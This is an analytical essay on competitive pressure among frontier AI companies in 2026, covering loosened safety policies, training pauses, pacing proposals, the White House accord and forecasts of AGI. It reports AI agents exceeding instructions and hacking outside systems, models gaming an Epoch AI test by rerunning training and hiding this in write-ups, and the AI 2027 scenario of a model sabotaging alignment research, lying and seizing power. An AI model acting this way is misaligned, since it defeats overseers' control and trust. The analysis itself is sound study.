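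Investors face a smaller version of the same problem. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worries about AI risk, did invest, and he thinks critics are wrong to suggest that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. But he accepts their criticism as fair under functional decision theory, in which you judge a choice by what would happen if everyone who reasons as you do made it. One careful investor or founder may add very little to the race, but so many people have acted on that reasoning that together they built most of the leading companies.

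### What happened to the promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most radical promise any of these companies has made. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

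By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Anthropic has the best safety grade of any company and models about as good as OpenAI's, so it is the obvious candidate for the help OpenAI's charter promises. The two were still competing in December. OpenAI can argue that the charter's condition hasn't been met, because it applies to a project that gets close "before we do" and OpenAI is about as close itself. OpenAI is also the only judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious. The promise would bind a company that had clearly fallen behind, but it does little in a close race, when the danger it describes is greatest.

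OpenAI broke a more concrete promise sooner. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

Both companies then added clauses to their safety policies that could let them loosen their requirements in response to a rival. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous capabilities. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable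 safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

These conditions make the clause less alarming than it sounds, and neither company is known to have used its version. But other companies could adopt the same reasoning. If every company may lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues found the same thing in their model, where how careful the leader can be depends on the runner-up.

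Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed its original commitment to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more hostile to regulation, so the rules it had hoped to inspire hadn't appeared. For much stronger models, the old policy would have required some security that one company couldn't achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Kaplan, its chief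 science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These changes are unusually direct evidence of race pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic both named their rivals as a reason for relaxing their rules. Competition wasn't Anthropic's only reason. Its tests would have been unclear even without rivals, but a company with no rivals could have waited for better ones. According to *Time*, Anthropic still says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. So how careful it will be depends partly on how far ahead it is.

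Zarkesh gives another example, from late 2026. Anthropic has agreements with some business customers to keep none of their data. It decided to end these agreements, presumably because it can't investigate misuse it has no record of, and then reversed the decision. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, notes that the scaling policy had reached version 3.4 by July and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

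Testing has become shorter too, at least at OpenAI. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the company had compressed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 had been given six months, and said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is surely true of some tests, but automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation.

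Some of the people responsible for precautions have described the pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell message quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, left and accused both leading companies of racing straight towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, which he put at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

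### OpenAI stops, twice

The best evidence that a leading company can still put safety first comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. It paused part of its training in August, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, and paused its most advanced training from 20 September to 1 October. Beaumont reports that the second pause followed disclosures that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That same month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

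OpenAI also changed its rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants these documents to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use to show a system is acceptably safe. It admits it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

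OpenAI published more rules on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Unlike most earlier safety policies, these rules cover models long before their release, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

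Still, both pauses came after something had gone wrong. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Stopping after an accident is more careful than never stopping, but a company that ignored a warning has still let the accident happen. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care, because OpenAI acted on its own researchers' concerns before customers had the model.

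Pausing may also have been easier for OpenAI than it would have been at another time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computers idled by a training pause can, in principle, serve customers. This makes the pauses a weaker test of what OpenAI would give up for safety, though it doesn't make them insincere.

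Anthropic has also made voluntary sacrifices. Even Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for delaying its next big training run, moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work, and letting outside evaluators into the company.

### Pacing

By the summer of 2026 many people in the industry had shifted from asking for a careful winner to asking for a slower race. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but he pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement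 to slow down. The closest thing was a plan from Hassabis, endorsed by other AI leaders, for a standards body to test frontier models across the industry.

Amodei published his first essay on the subject in mid-September. Two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group with greater capabilities could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

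1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on it, because evaluators inside the companies could verify that each company was keeping its word. In the November essay, Amodei also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would give governments some control over the speed of development. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

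Other leaders were also becoming more open to slowing down. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, and he and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

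It is much less clear what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice, which lets supporters promise benefits it might not bring and opponents attack plans nobody has proposed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is one of the more concrete proposals. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and gives most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over.

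A cap like this would hurt companies less than a pause, because they could earn money from the computers they took away from research. But any measure would favour some companies over others. In November OpenAI published the losses of its models, which measure how badly a model predicts text, and suggested using such figures to set the pace. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because labs guard these numbers closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Kaplan has also published training curves from Anthropic. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may expect a rule based on loss to suit its own position, and that loss is only a rough guide to danger, because later training and safeguards change what a model does.

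### The White House accord

The only agreement the companies have signed is a one-page accord, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 by Trump, Amodei, Musk, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord does not address speed, but it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

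Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Some companies were already following part of it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that reducing the danger would take legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

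The accord could still help, because its auditors might catch a company that ignores its own staff's warnings, as OpenAI reportedly did. All the main American contenders signed, so none of them loses much ground to the others by hiring an auditor. The accord resembles the drug companies' promise in 2020 to complete their vaccine trials, but it has no regulators to back it up.

### Can nobody slow down alone?

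Sceptics think the companies' behaviour matters more than their essays. In the forum post of 28 September, rahulxyz recalls that the heads of the same companies signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and then sped up. In the weeks after they agreed on the need for pacing, OpenAI and Anthropic released several models that seemed to beat their previous best. rahulxyz concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes Amodei's concern more seriously but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked for the race to slow down; a leader may benefit from a rule that holds every company in place.

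Releases are an imperfect measure of pace. A model that came out in late September had probably finished most of its training before Amodei's essay appeared, and he had said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Releasing a tested model can also be safer than secretly using a stronger one to build its successor. A better measure would be how fast the companies' unreleased models are improving, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, the sceptics were right about 2026. They are less convincing when they dismiss every warning as marketing, since it is hard to see what OpenAI gained commercially by holding back a finished model.

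The companies argue that none of them can safely slow down alone, because the others would continue and the world would get the same AI from somebody less careful. Models of unilateral restraint give this some support, since one lab slowing down alone usually achieves far less in them than a common rule. But the same argument also brought these companies into the race, and each can use it to explain why the others should slow down first.

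Governments now apply this argument to whole countries. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei similarly rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American frontier would slow China down too. Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal, although this wouldn't hold back a company that made its own discoveries. Parrack thinks America's advantage in computing power gives it room to slow down.

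The events of 2026 also show that the companies can do more alone than they claim. OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model, and Anthropic delayed a large training run, yet both were still at the front in December. A leading company can evidently give up some weeks, and perhaps a few months, without losing its place, though none has yet tried giving up a year.

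## How do timelines and the size of the lead change the outcome?

A project that is ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to the length of its lead on precautions and still finish first, as long as the rival doesn't speed up. Suppose the precautions it wants would take six months. With a nine-month lead, it can take all of them and still finish three months ahead. With a three-month lead, it has time for only half, and has to choose between skipping the rest and finishing three months behind the rival.

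Real schedules slip, so a lead only improves the odds. In the bell-curve model, with a standard deviation of two years for each project and a correlation of 0.9, a six-month safety delay has these effects:

| Lead | Careful project wins, no delay | Careful project wins, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 61% | 39% |
| Nine months | 80% | 61% |

The delay costs about 20 percentage points in both cases, but only the project with the longer lead is still the favourite afterwards.

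A project can use each month of its lead only once, so a careful leader has good reason to save most of them for the end, when its systems are most capable and most need testing. The leader also has to know how long its lead is, and governments in earlier races often misjudged this.

### When AI speeds up the research

Suppose the leader reaches a point where AI triples the pace of its research. It has 18 months of ordinary work left before AGI, which it can now do in six. A rival three months behind reaches the same point three months later. How much time the leader can spend on precautions depends on what AI then does for the rival:

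| Rival's pace from that point | Leader could finish in | Rival finishes in | Time the leader can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| Doubled | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Tripled | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |

If the rival gets the same speedup, the leader's budget is still three months. Acceleration helps a careful leader only when the rival can't match it, perhaps because the rival has fewer computers. Parrack expects an advantage in computing power to matter more as AI improves, because more computing power will increasingly mean more AI researchers. That makes the upper rows plausible for an American leader with a Chinese rival.

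The bottom row looks closer to the truth for the American leaders. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own account of the speedup in September. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own.

AI might also shorten the time that precautions take. If it triples the pace of alignment research too, six months of that work would take two months and fit within a three-month lead. Precautions that require waiting, or people reading what the AI has done, wouldn't speed up as much.

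Acceleration also makes the leader more reluctant to stop. Each month's pause now gives up three months of ordinary progress, and a six-month pause lasts as long as all the remaining work. Pistillo and colleagues explain why the temptation to keep going grows, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. A process can run only as fast as its slowest stage allows, so people hold up the work more as their share of it shrinks.

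If AI does nine-tenths of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research runs ten times as fast as when people did everything. Handing AI half of the remaining tenth makes it 20 times as fast. Handing over that same amount of work at the start would have sped research up by only about 5%.

Much of the work people still do is checking the AI's work, which is a precaution. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The company also reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person. The leading project therefore gains most from dropping human checks when its AI is doing the work that most needs them.

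### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario about using up a lead, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AI makes its research 25 times as fast as people could manage alone, and DeepCent's AI makes its research ten times as fast. At those speeds, DeepCent needs five months to do the research OpenBrain does in two.

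OpenBrain's safety team then finds circumstantial evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government officials has to decide, and the story splits in two at this point.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months and China offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. By mid-2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone.

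In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

OpenBrain recovers from this because the president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method and hopes it works.

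The hopeful ending in *AI 2027* depends on hardware and a cooperative government as well as on caution. A company with the same two-month lead but no extra computers might have made the same careful decision and lost. The race ending also suggests that a longer lead doesn't automatically make a company more careful, since OpenBrain's leaders treat their lead as a reason to continue.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they chose how the committee voted, so the story isn't evidence of how likely a real company would be to stop. In the Intelligence Rising games, no team with a finished system waited.

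### How leads leak away

A rival that can copy the leader doesn't need to match its pace. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe several ways knowledge has passed from leaders to rivals. The simplest is publication. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

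Researchers also take what they know with them when they change companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's answers, a practice known as distillation, as MiniMax did with Claude. Anthropic has described similar campaigns by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and says the three companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Open-weight releases make copying even easier. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

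Sometimes rivals can follow the leader once they learn that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but its rivals now knew that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Theft could transfer far more at once. Arbel and Tokson think AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because the models are stored in private companies' networked data centres, where security is often too weak to stop a capable government.

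None of these routes gives a rival the leader's computers. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals an earlier OpenBrain model and gets it working, but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power. Some leads have lasted for decades for a similar reason. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

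Hurrying helps the leader less than it seems to when rivals can easily copy its advances. If a rival reproduces every advance within four months, the leader stays four months ahead whether it moves quickly or slowly, because moving faster only gives the rival more to copy. At either speed, it would lose its lead if it delayed six months for safety.

### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson conclude that America's race with China isn't really a race, because no single event would settle it the way the first landing settled the race to the Moon. Military advantages from AI will spread as earlier weapons did, and customers switch easily between models. They argue that either country could win a lasting victory only by conquering the other or permanently disabling its AI research. If they are right, a careful project that slips into second place has lost little, and most of the pressure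 to cut precautions comes from the mistaken belief that there is a race to win.

People who expect recursive self-improvement think a lead could grow until it is decisive. In one version of the argument, a commenter on the AI blog Interconnects says AI may be able to do all of a lab's research engineering within a few years. People without AI help would then need perhaps five more years to automate the rest of AI research, but the AI engineers would shorten that. The companies also expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", a phrase quoted by Pistillo and colleagues.

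Arbel and Tokson reply that this requires exponential growth, whereas most technologies bring diminishing returns. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and they expect rivals to catch up once their own AI begins improving itself.

If AI capability grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, a rival three months behind on the same path stays behind by the same ratio. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the doubling time is now about four months, which would make the leader 1.7 times as capable. The ratio grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter, and it shrinks if the doubling time gets longer.

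The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That weakens one of Arbel and Tokson's objections. But OpenAI is accelerating too, and faster research hasn't yet put Anthropic far ahead of it.

The race has a finish line if a leader can reach a point where it could stop everyone else from finishing. Whether that point exists affects how much the winner gains more than how dangerous the race is. Arbel and Tokson compare building superintelligence before solving alignment to racing towards a brick wall, and a single project doing so could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

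### When might AGI arrive?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would more than meet the usual definition of AGI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

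METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before influenced them most. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the date in several ways, including these:

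| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Group's own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because two of the methods use Anthropic's figures directly or through METR. The first date moves later if the model also has to match a slower pace in May 2026.

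METR's estimate is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured speedup at 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. Including every developer's models reduces it to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be only about 1.2, which is the figure the forecasters use for May.

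The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. When *AI 2027* came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later, and they aren't sure why it was so wrong. Since one report could change the forecast this much, it could easily change again.

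A test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), gives a more direct reason for doubt. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training an AI after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen and in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

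GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

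These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic can work twice as fast while people choose the ideas and check the results, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to do both itself. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Still, it suggests that the last part of AI research may be harder to automate than a straight-line extrapolation implies. A careless leader that handed its research over to AI too early could also lose months to unchecked results.

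### Short timelines or long ones?

If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, one of today's three leaders will almost certainly build it. FutureSearch doesn't expect the new labs to have caught up by then, and Chinese companies will probably still be short of chips. The three leaders also have the best safety grades, so a short timeline makes it less likely that a much more careless project will build AGI first.

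When AGI is close, every precaution reduces a project's chance of finishing first by more, because finishing times are easier to predict and luck is less likely to make up for a delay. Short timelines also leave little time to do alignment research, pass laws, negotiate with China or secure the data centres. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

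A longer timeline allows more of this work, and better alignment methods could shorten the safety delay. It also gives newcomers time to raise money and makes catching up cheaper. Some newcomers will be careless, and the current ranking of projects could change completely.

One response is to hurry now and be careful later. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts a "competition" view, which is mainly about who gets there first, with a "caution" view, which is mainly about not rushing. It says someone with the caution view might still want to hurry now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time. This works only if rivals can't copy the advances that produce the lead, and if the leader then uses the lead to slow down. The post also suggests that people will probably overrate competition, partly because speeding up a favoured country or company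 is exciting and pays well.

The lead a careful project needs depends on how hard alignment is, and specialists disagree enormously about that. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

Eli Lifland is among those who think no existing lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He would have them resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

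The AI Futures Project's longer plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an open race, adding contenders would raise the odds of a careless winner. The plan therefore needs an agreement on speed that binds all of these companies and countries for more than a decade.
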